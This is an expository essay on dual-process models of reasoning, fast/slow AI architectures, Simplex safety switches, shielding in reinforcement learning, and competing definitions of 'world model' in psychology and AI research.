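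A theory can keep exclusivity and remain consistent if it assumes that people never switch on their own, and deliberate only when someone tells them to or when no intuition comes to mind. That would explain why some people give the tempting answer, but not how others work out the other answer unprompted. De Neys concludes that a theory can have exclusivity or a reliable internal switch, but not both.

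### Competing intuitions

De Neys gives up exclusivity. If practice has made the correct answer intuitive as well as the tempting one, System 1 can register the conflict between them without help from System 2. In his model each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which can rise and fall over time, and uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|,$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the two strengths. Deliberation starts when $U$ rises above a threshold and stops when $U$ falls below it again. The table applies the formula to invented strengths, with a threshold of 0.7.

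| Situation | $I_1$ | $I_2$ | $U$ | Deliberation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wrong intuition, weak right one | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| Two intuitions of similar strength | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| One strong intuition | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| No intuition | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Deliberation can end because it changes the strengths of the intuitions. If two intuitions have strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, suppressing the weaker one to 0.3 would reduce $U$ to 0.5. Deliberation can also raise $U$, for instance when a person looks for a reason to support the stronger intuition and finds none.

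De Neys says the formula is probably too simple. It assigns the same uncertainty to two intuitions of strength 0.1 as to two of strength 0.9, although a conflict between weak intuitions may not be worth much thought. He suggests multiplying $U$ by both strengths, which would give 0.01 and 0.81. However, that version equals zero whenever an intuition is missing, so unlike the original formula, it would never prompt a person with no idea at all to deliberate.

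Strong wrong intuitions matter most for safety. They produce little uncertainty, so under De Neys's model people will not deliberate when they are confidently mistaken. De Neys accepts that his mechanism can fail in this way, and says it explains how switching can succeed but doesn't guarantee that it will. He also accepts that people in unfamiliar domains have had no chance to make the right answer intuitive. If an unfamiliar situation prompts no intuition, uncertainty is highest and deliberation begins. But if the situation looks familiar and prompts a confident wrong answer, no competing intuition triggers deliberation.

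In a commentary published with the article, the psychologists Rakefet Ackerman and Kinga Morsanyi object that under this rule people who cannot resolve their uncertainty are "doomed to think forever". Real people give up, admit that they don't know, or ask for help. In Ackerman's model, people demand less confidence in an answer the longer they think, and they set a time limit for each problem. Ackerman and Morsanyi also object that the threshold is unexplained, even though instructions, time pressure, ability and anxiety all affect how long people reason.

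De Neys replies that he had already suggested that deliberation might stop because of the time and effort further thought takes. He had not built this into his model, but says Ackerman's model might be a good way to do so. The objection applies to machines too, because a robot with a deadline needs a rule for what to do if it is still uncertain when time runs out.

### Confidence and cost as triggers

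Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, describe a design called SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", that has such a rule. It contains fast solvers, slow solvers and a "metacognitive" module that chooses between them. (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.) The module works in three steps:

1. A fast solver proposes an answer based on past experience, with a confidence score.
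2. A quick assessment accepts that answer if too little time or memory remains for a fuller assessment, or if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake.
3. Otherwise, a fuller assessment estimates how much the slow solver would improve the result, and starts it only if the improvement is worth the cost.

In symbols, the last step starts the slow solver when

$$E[R_{\text{slow}}] - E[R_{\text{fast}}] > C_{\text{slow}},$$

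where $E[R]$ is the expected reward from each solver and $C_{\text{slow}}$ the cost of running the slow one. To estimate the fast solver's reward, the module multiplies the expected value of its answer by its confidence. Suppose the answer is worth 10 and the confidence is 0.9, which gives 9. A slow solver with an expected reward of 9.5 and a cost of 1 would stay off. If the confidence fell to 0.6, the difference would be 3.5 and the slow solver would start.

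SOFAI avoids the circularity that De Neys identified because the module uses the slow solver's past record rather than its answer to the current problem. The module's estimates are therefore only as reliable as that record. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues assume that the system has enough experience of exactly the same problem, which is unlikely in the unfamiliar situations where a hasty answer may be most dangerous.

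The slow solver's effect on safety depends on what the designer includes in the reward, because no other part of the rule accounts for harm. Even if the reward includes harm, a very unlikely disaster may have little effect on its expected value. The time limit is a more direct concern, because SOFAI adopts the fast answer without further examination when resources run short. That default is reasonable for a puzzle but poor for a machine that could injure someone.

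*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), which thanks Kahneman for his support of the project, tested SOFAI on finding paths through a grid. The combined system made high-quality decisions faster than either kind of solver alone. The published comparison gives only average path length, reward and time, so it supports a claim about efficiency but does not show how bad the worst paths were.

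A later version, in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (2025), uses a language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. Its "System 1" is the kind of model that Roitman calls System 2. The metacognitive module evaluates the quality of the proposed solution, the available resources and each solver's past performance.

Roitman describes a simpler switch, called a cascade, which accepts the fast model's answer if its confidence is at least $\theta$ and otherwise passes the problem to the slow model. This requires the fast model to be well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. The probability of an error is then

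$$\Pr(c \ge \theta,\ \text{fast model wrong}) + \Pr(c < \theta,\ \text{slow model wrong}),$$

where $c$ is the fast model's confidence. If the cascade accepts 80 percent of the fast answers, and 2 percent of those are wrong, they contribute an error rate of 1.6 percent. Even a perfect slow model would leave those errors in place, because it never sees them.

Accepting fewer of the fast model's answers helps only if the slow model makes different mistakes. Roitman cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch that compared a fast grading program with several language models. On the fast program's most confident mistakes, about 96 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, about 50 percent would have. Even with the best possible thresholds, a cascade was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single grader.

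The fast model can also serve as the safety check. In one agent design Roitman describes, a language model proposes an action and a small classifier estimates the probability that it is safe. If the estimate is too low, the agent blocks the action and prompts the language model to revise it. Roitman labels the classifier System 1 and the language model System 2, so System 1 restrains System 2, the opposite of what a reader of popular psychology would expect. The protection depends on how often the classifier misses a dangerous action, which a tester can measure.

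### Robots that run at two rates

Figure's *Helix* describes a controller for the company's humanoid robots. Its System 2, a network with 7 billion parameters, reads a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and an instruction. Seven to nine times a second, it represents the goal as a list of numbers and writes the list to shared memory. System 1, with 80 million parameters, combines the latest list with a more recent image and issues 200 movement commands a second.

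System 2 runs continuously in the background, so nothing triggers it. It updates eight times a second. Between updates, System 1 issues 25 commands, and a hand moving at one metre per second travels 12.5 centimetres. This is close to the parallel arrangement that De Neys considers too wasteful for a brain. Figure's robots can use it because each network has its own processor, but System 1 still acts without waiting for System 2's next update, which might call for a different action.

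Figure describes no step in which System 2 inspects a movement and stops it, and even the estimate of how much of the task is complete comes from System 1. Figure trained the two networks together to reproduce movements that human operators had made by remote control, so System 2 learned to send whatever numbers helped System 1 imitate the operators. If the operators stopped when something went wrong, the networks may have learned some of that caution, but someone would have to test for it.

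NVIDIA's robot model, *GR00T N1*, also runs System 2 on a fixed schedule, ten times a second. System 1 produces 120 movements a second in batches of 16. Each batch takes about 64 milliseconds to generate and covers about 133 milliseconds of movement. System 1 generates the actions using information from System 2 about the scene and the goal, although NVIDIA's announcement for developers calls System 2 a "methodical thinking system" that enables robots to "plan the right actions". The design as described gives System 2 no separate safety check on the movements.

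Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a new third network, System 0, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure writes that System 0 ensures every motion happens "smoothly, safely, and stably", so the safety claim is about the fastest network, while System 2 still sets goals. System 0 learned in simulation from more than 1,000 hours of human movement and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

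A learned controller may well balance better than the code it replaced, but Figure gives no failure rate for System 0 and no conditions under which the claim holds, so the claim describes a design goal. In the company's main demonstration, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. This is impressive as a test of ability, but one success is little evidence about rare falls or collisions.

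### A switch with a proof

Control engineers have developed a switch whose safety they can prove under stated assumptions. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, sets out the idea behind it, which is to use a simple component to keep a complex one under control. The paper also questions the common belief that building software in several different ways makes a system robust. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides based on Sha's, shows the resulting design. A safety check decides whether the output comes from a complex subsystem, which performs better but is less reliable, or a simple one, which is highly reliable.

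Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such methods are becoming more important as controllers include unverified machine learning.

The proof depends on an invariant, a condition that remains true at every step. The invariant is that the system is in a state from which the backup controller can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the admissible states as those that satisfy every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable states, $\mathcal{R}$, are a subset of these, and if the backup takes over in one of them, every later state is recoverable too. A car moving at high speed one metre from a wall is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

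Let $f(s, u, w)$ be the state that follows $s$ when the controller takes action $u$ and a disturbance $w$ occurs, such as a gust of wind. If $b(s)$ is the backup's action, engineers have to prove in advance that

$$f(s, b(s), w) \in \mathcal{R} \quad \text{for every } s \in \mathcal{R} \text{ and every allowed } w.$$

While the system runs, a decision module lets the complex controller take an action $u$ only if $f(s, u, w)$ is also in $\mathcal{R}$ for every allowed $w$. Otherwise the backup acts. The next state is recoverable either way, so a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one and never violates a safety constraint.

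This switch avoids De Neys's circle because the decision module only has to test whether recovery will remain possible, which doesn't require finding the best action. Similarly, a person can reject 10 cents without knowing what the ball costs. The proof also holds for any complex controller, including a neural network, a slow planner or a badly written program.

The component that steps in is the simple one, and it may do no reasoning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. Engineers did the careful thinking when they designed and tested the manoeuvre.

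Simplex designs also handle deadlines differently from SOFAI. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes variants that check a proposed series of commands while the system is running. If the check takes too long, the system uses a stored safe series, whereas SOFAI would accept the unchecked proposal.

Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the complex controller, just as De Neys needs one for ending deliberation. Switching too quickly between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends waiting long enough for the backup to stabilise the system before switching back.

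### When a car has to brake

Suppose a complex controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller simply brakes. The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the switch and then reduce the speed by 5 metres per second every second. If $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay and $a$ the braking rate, the car needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 + 40 = 50 \text{ metres}.$$

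The switch must therefore act by the time the car is 50 metres from the obstacle. A real decision module checks at intervals, so it needs a margin. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the speed is constant, the car can travel 2 metres between checks, so the module should switch at the first check that finds the car less than 52 metres away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general technique, in which engineers shrink the recoverable region according to how fast the state can change between checks.

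Now suppose the road is slippery and allows only 2.5 metres per second squared of braking. The required distance becomes

$$d = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 2.5} = 10 + 80 = 90 \text{ metres}.$$

A car that switches at 50 metres will hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, even though the software works as designed. The proof is valid, but it assumes harder braking than the road allows, so it no longer applies.

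The designers could assume the road is always slippery and switch at 90 metres, but the car would then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads. They could limit the car to about 14.6 metres per second, the speed from which it can stop within 50 metres on the slippery road. They could also estimate the road's grip during the journey, but the guarantee would then depend on the accuracy of the estimate.

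The guarantee depends on the recovery region and the braking assumption, not on how fast the complex controller computes. A planner that takes ten seconds to plan and a network that reacts in five milliseconds both have to give up control at 50 metres. The half-second delay in the switch and the brakes does matter.

Shielding applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trying out actions. Because some of those actions could be dangerous, engineers add a shield that blocks any action that would make a later violation unavoidable. If the car is 60 metres from the obstacle, the shield would block holding its speed for a full second, which would bring it to 40 metres. It would still allow holding that speed for 0.1 seconds, which would bring the car only to 58 metres. Unlike a Simplex switch, which hands control to the backup, a shield of this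 kind lets the learning program choose among the remaining actions.

To build a shield, engineers need a model of how each action changes the situation. They can start by marking the crash states, then work backwards, marking any state in which every available action might lead to a marked state. When no further states qualify, the program can still avoid a crash from any unmarked state. The shield works during training and afterwards, but only against dangers that appear in the model. A shield built with the dry-road braking rate would permit the same collision on the slippery road.

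Braking is only one of the assumptions. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 3 metres, the switch has to act 3 metres earlier. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car is immediately outside the recoverable region, so a proof that covers pedestrians would have to limit the car's speed beforehand. The safety software also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating-system fault crashes the backup or the decision module, the guarantee is lost.

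A recovery region is harder to find for a household robot than for a car. A car can usually brake to a halt and stay there, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-step may fall on someone. Its designers would also have to define the admissible states for a kitchen where people, pets and hot pans move around. They could begin with a narrower property, such as keeping the arm slow enough to stop before it reaches a person one metre away. A proof of that property would not cover many other harms, such as those from dropping a pan.

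## What "world model" means in psychology and in AI

The proofs behind shields and Simplex switches depend on a description of how each action changes the situation, such as how hard a car can brake. Many AI researchers would call such a description a world model, but they also use the term for video generators and patterns inside language models, among other things. Psychologists had already given "mental model" more than one meaning. A system can have a world model in one sense but not in another, so anyone who relies on the term in a safety argument has to specify the sense.

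### Models in the head

Craik proposed that people carry small-scale models of reality, by which he meant models that share the structure of what they represent, not pictures of it. He described prediction in three steps. A person translates an external event into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine built from pulleys. It looks nothing like the sea, but its parts combine movements the way the pulls of the sun and moon combine, so its output follows the height of the water. Such a model captures only the relations its builder put in, so Kelvin's machine could not predict a storm surge.

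Edward Tolman's evidence for maps in rats included a 1946 experiment in which he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by one roundabout path. They then blocked that path and offered 18 new ones that fanned out from the same starting table. More rats (36 percent) chose a path that led almost straight to where the food had been than chose any other. A rat that had learned only a sequence of turns would have had no reason to prefer that path. However, a lamp hung near the food, and critics later pointed out that the rats may have headed for the light. Tolman's "cognitive map" was also more limited than Craik's model, because a map records where things are but does not by itself predict what will happen when something changes.

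The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird applied the idea to verbal reasoning in his 1983 book *Mental Models*. On his theory, people who hear a set of premises imagine a situation in which the premises are true, read a conclusion off it, and may then look for another situation that refutes the conclusion. Suppose a cup is to the left of a plate and the plate is to the left of a jug. Only one order fits, so the cup must be to the left of the jug. If instead the cup and the jug are both to the left of the plate, two orders fit:

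- cup, jug, plate
- jug, cup, plate

Someone who imagines only the first arrangement will wrongly conclude that the cup is to the left of the jug. The theory therefore predicts more mistakes on problems that allow several arrangements, and many experiments have found this pattern.

### Doubts about mental models

In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Donald Norman, who studied how people use machines, found that people's models of everyday devices were incomplete and unstable. They forgot details, confused similar devices and had little ability to "run" a model in their heads to see what would happen. Some calculator users pressed the clear key several times when once was enough, because they did not trust their understanding of the machine.

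People also overrate the models they have. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how the devices worked. Participants lowered their ratings after trying to explain. The drop was larger for devices than for facts or for procedures such as recipes, so general overconfidence does not fully explain it. Feeling that one understands something is therefore poor evidence of having a working model of it.

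Lance Rips objected to the theory itself in *Mental Muddles* (1986). He argued that a model in the head is still a mental representation, and that calling it a model does not explain how it comes to be about the world. He also thought that rules could explain much of the reasoning that other psychologists attributed to models. In the example of the cup and the jug, a person might apply the rule that if one object is left of a second, and the second is left of a third, then the first is left of the third, without imagining a table.

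Other critics doubted that skilled action needs a detailed internal model. James Gibson held that the light reaching a moving animal contains most of the information the animal needs to act. Later researchers gave the example of a fielder who can reach the right place to catch a ball without calculating its path, by running so that the ball seems to rise at a steady speed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a similar view of machines. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recounts his 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action. This is good advice when a robot can look again, because a fresh camera image is usually more reliable than an old prediction. But a sensor detects only what has already begun to happen. To avoid knocking a pan off the stove, a robot must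 anticipate the fall before it touches the handle, either through an explicit prediction or through a habit learned from similar cases.

### Does the mind run a physics engine?

Psychologists have tested one version of Craik's proposal in detail. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (2013), Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum suggested that people judge physical scenes by running quick, rough simulations, much as a video game computes how objects fall. Someone who wonders whether a tower of blocks will topple would follow three steps:

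1. Estimate where each block is and what it is like, with some random error.
2. Apply simple physical rules over short intervals to see how the blocks move.
3. Repeat with different random errors and note how often the tower falls.

In symbols, the person's estimate after $n$ runs is

$$P(\text{fall}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the tower falls in run $i$ and 0 otherwise. A tower that falls in three of four runs gets an estimate of 75 percent.

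For towers of ten blocks, the model's answers correlated with people's average judgements at 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. According to *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), an article on common sense in AI, the same model fits data from five tasks and reproduces several human illusions and biases. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* applies the approach to liquids.

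These results changed the view left by early studies, which stressed how badly people understand mechanics. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* reports that people misjudge very sparse displays but do much better in richer settings. For instance, when they catch a falling ball, they correctly adjust the timing and strength of their muscle activity to its mass and the height it falls from.

In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus (2015) accept that simulation sometimes plays a role in physical reasoning but see severe limits to what it can explain. They point out that people's accuracy varies widely between tasks even when the underlying physics is the same, which is hard to explain if people use a single simulation engine for most physical reasoning. Simulation also needs details that people often lack. A hiker knows that water will stay in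 a closed flask all day without knowing the flask's exact shape or the route, but a physics engine would need both.

Davis and Marcus also suggest that the idea came from computer science. Computer scientists do virtually all physical reasoning with physics engines, so it is "hardly surprising" that some of them wondered whether people do the same. This fits Gigerenzer's history of tools that became theories of mind. *Life and Understanding* raises a related objection to Battaglia and colleagues' model, which ran on an existing software library, the Open Dynamics Engine. Even if the model's answers match people's, other evidence is needed to show that the brain reaches them in the same way.

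A more direct challenge came from Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues in *Broken Physics* (2020). In every simulated run in which a ball hits a box and the box falls over, the ball hits the box. If people count runs, they should therefore obey

$$P(\text{hit and fall}) \le P(\text{hit}).$$

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely various outcomes were. In three experiments, with 60, 180 and 100 participants, people tended to rate a combination of two events as more likely than one of those events alone.

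Ilona Bass and colleagues replied in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* (2021), proposing that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant to the question. A person asked about one event may leave out an object that they would include if asked about two. The two answers then come from different simulations and need not obey the inequality. Their model of this process closely matched participants' judgements, including the errors.

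The dispute remains open because accurately predicting people's answers does not show how they reached them. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that people's predictions match noisy simulations on a variety of tasks, but that a sufficiently general set of rules might do as well. *When it all falls down* keeps the term "mental physics engine" but defines it as something that simulation, rules or a mixture of the two could implement. Defined this way, the term mostly names an ability and no longer implies Battaglia's mechanism.

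Human intuition is therefore weaker support for a robot's simulator than the phrase "physics engine" suggests. If Bass and colleagues are right, people manage by ignoring whatever looks irrelevant. A safety check that did the same would miss any accident involving an object it had ignored.

### Five things AI researchers call a world model

In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts the results of actions. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability

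$$P(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

that situation $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. This is close to the predictor in LeCun's controller, though his works on abstract descriptions of situations. The table compares it with four other uses of the term.

| Sense | What it takes in | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-conditioned predictor | A situation and an action | The next situation, or probabilities for it | The predictor a planner consults |
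| Video or environment generator | A prompt or earlier images, sometimes with a user's commands | Images, or a scene to explore | OpenAI's Sora, Google's Genie 3 |
| State representation in a language model | The text so far | Internal numbers that reflect the current situation | A board position inside a network trained on lists of moves |
| Formal description for verification | Rules that engineers have written or approved | Every outcome the rules allow | Equations for a braking car |
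| Probability distribution over theories | Evidence | A probability for each theory, and through them for each outcome | Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" |

The board position example comes from a 2023 experiment that Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, call a landmark. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board. They found that a probe could read each piece's position from the network's internal numbers. Gupta and Pruthi add that other research suggests such models are collections of learned rules of thumb rather than clean, human-like models.

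Gupta and Pruthi also dispute the inference from "has a world model" to "understands the world". They borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a network of falling dominoes tests whether a number is prime. For the input 641, one domino never falls. A model that tracks each domino can trace this back to the start through neighbours that never fell either, but it leaves out the explanation a person would give, which is that 641 is prime. The model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states, but Gupta and Pruthi reply that a framework that admits any abstract concept as a state explains less and is harder to refute. They object to using a world model as evidence of understanding, but don't claim that AI systems cannot understand.

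Some definitions do not require prediction. Marcus, as *AI and World Models* quotes him, defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of entities in some part of the world. A hotel's record of which rooms are occupied seems to qualify, although it cannot predict what happens if someone leaves a tap running. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) requires only that a model capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Using this definition in a safety argument therefore means asking what the model's purpose was. A model built to help a robot keep its balance may not represent temperature, and so could not represent a burn.

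### Whether video generators count

The sharpest disagreement concerns systems that produce images. LeCun's 2026 slides list four things world models should not be: world simulators, digital twins, generative models and video generation systems. In his view, they should be predictors that take account of actions and work "in abstract representation space".

World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the company, sorts world models into three groups. Renderers produce images for people to look at, simulators produce physically faithful descriptions of scenes, and planners choose actions. She counts video models as renderers and considers simulators the most consequential group. World Labs sells a product that generates three-dimensional environments, so it has a commercial interest in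 a definition that covers such work. LeCun has a commercial interest too, because AMI Labs builds the kind of predictor he favours.

A robot controller that counts as a world model under Li's definition could be an example of a system without one under LeCun's. Li's planners include vision-language-action models, which take an image and an instruction and produce a robot's next movement. LeCun uses "System 1" for a model that maps a situation directly to an action, and he says such a model has "no way to imagine the effect of actions".

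Other researchers define the term differently. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2025) reports that NVIDIA defines world models as systems that learn how environments change and generate videos of them. Danijar Hafner and colleagues require predictions that depend on actions. *Are there humans in world models?* (Chatellier, 2026), a report from the French data protection authority's innovation lab, excludes Sora and Google's Veo because a viewer of a finished video cannot ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. This objection does not apply to interactive generators such as Genie 3, which respond to a user's commands as they run.

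LeCun has a technical reason for rejecting generators. Suppose a ball is equally likely to bounce to position −1 or +1, and a network trains to minimise the average squared error of a single prediction $x$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)^2 = x^2 + 1.$$

The best prediction is $x = 0$, a place where the ball never goes. The same averaging over a whole image produces a blur. Generators can avoid this by sampling one possible future at a time, and recent video models produce sharp pictures. LeCun also objects that they still have to predict every detail, including many that don't matter. A predictor that works on abstract descriptions can ignore the movement of leaves on a tree.

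Ignoring details creates a safety problem, because someone has to know that they are irrelevant. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees with LeCun that a perfect image should not be the goal, but values reconstruction for showing what an abstract description has lost. If an image rebuilt from a robot's description of a kitchen shows the table without the toddler's hand at its edge, an engineer can see the problem. The Shanghai team also warns that a generator may produce strikingly realistic video and still be unreliable for control. World Labs concedes much the same about renderers. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but fall apart if someone tries to drive through the streets below.

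### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Accurate predictions can be misleading evidence that a network has learned a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that contains no information about the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of board positions, because a column is rarely full.

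Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two tests, compression and distinction, based on situations instead of single steps. In the compression test, a network with the right model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. In the distinction test, it should recognise continuations that are legal after one sequence but illegal after another that leads to a different situation.

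They applied the tests to networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering. The training data for each route contained only a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. In the table, 1.00 is a perfect score.

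| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision measures what share of the differences the network draws between two situations are real, and recall measures what share of the real differences it finds.

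The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new journeys. Yet when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, it usually allowed different continuations depending on the route already taken. Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a map from the random-route network's directions. The result contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. When they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors do not explain the difference.

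Vafa and colleagues exposed the faults by forcing detours. They sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a valid way to the destination. The shortest-route network completed 99 percent of journeys without detours, 66 percent with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, and only 6 percent with a 10 percent chance. The network trained on random routes, which included many more unusual situations, performed far better. It still completed 97 percent of journeys when random legal turns replaced half of its choices.

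A probe could identify the current intersection from a network's internal numbers more than nine times in ten, even in networks that failed the other tests. But those networks did not consistently use the location to decide which turns were possible. Finding a representation of the current state, as researchers did for Othello, is therefore weak evidence that a network, including a language model, can predict what follows from that state.

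Large language models showed a similar gap on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. Current models are much stronger and might score differently, but a high score on the puzzles alone would not establish whether they have a world model.

### From Kepler to Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied the question in physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. Then they gave it a small amount of extra training to output the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have been able to do this with little extra training, but this network's outputs implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one part of the data to another.

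Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network generalises from a few examples. If the network relies on a given world model, its predictions about new cases should depend only on the features that matter in that world model. In Othello, the networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, although two boards with the same legal moves can have pieces in different places.

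*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to design choices. The original network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. At the start of training, it represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones, and it never learned a precise map of space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples so that small errors would not build up. They also limited how much of the past the network could use.

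The last change had the most interesting effect. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law of gravity gives a planet's next position from its two most recent ones:

$$\vec{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\vec{r}(t) - \vec{r}(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM\,\vec{r}(t)}{|\vec{r}(t)|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec{r}$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $M$ the sun's mass and $G$ a constant. Nothing earlier matters. With a long view of the past, the network fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points and continued the curve, as Johannes Kepler had done. With a short view, it developed internal representations of the forces.

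Both networks can predict an undisturbed orbit. If an asteroid hit the planet, an ellipse fitted to the old positions would predict the wrong path, while a calculation from forces could continue from the new position and speed. This is an expectation rather than one of Liu and colleagues' results, because their orbits include no collisions. Such cases matter for a planner because every action a robot takes is a similar disturbance.

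### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, however it was designed or trained. By "world model" they mean a predictor of what will happen given an action. Their proof gives a procedure for recovering this model from the agent's choices.

Suppose a robot slips with probability $p$ each time it crosses a wet patch, and an observer wants to learn $p$ without watching the floor. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways:

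- Press the left button, then cross the patch 20 times and slip at most $k$ times.
- Press the right button, then cross the patch 20 times and slip more than $k$ times.

A capable robot presses the button for the easier option. If $p$ is 0.35, the chance of slipping at most 6 times is about 42 percent, and at most 7 times about 60 percent. So the robot presses the right button when $k$ is 6 and the left button when $k$ is 7. The observer sees the change and estimates $p$ as 7/20, or 0.35.

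The theorem covers agents that always succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, on every goal with up to $n$ steps. For such an agent, the error in each estimated probability $\hat{P}$ is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $n$ is 101, the error is at most about 0.075. It shrinks as the agent masters longer goals. In a small simulated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a model with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

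This result is a serious reply to Brooks because it shows that an agent cannot become very general without learning how the world works, though it does not count against his simpler robots. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can choose optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations and fixed rules, that the agent can see the whole situation, and that its choices involve no randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Surprisingly, even an agent that cannot tell any two situations apart must then have the right probabilities built into its choices, because the goals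 refer to the true situations and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without a model of the underlying world.

Richens and colleagues use "contain" in a limited sense. Their theorem shows that an agent's choices encode a world model, but not that the agent consults it when planning. Similarly, a cook's recipes may reflect facts about chemistry even if the cook only memorized them.

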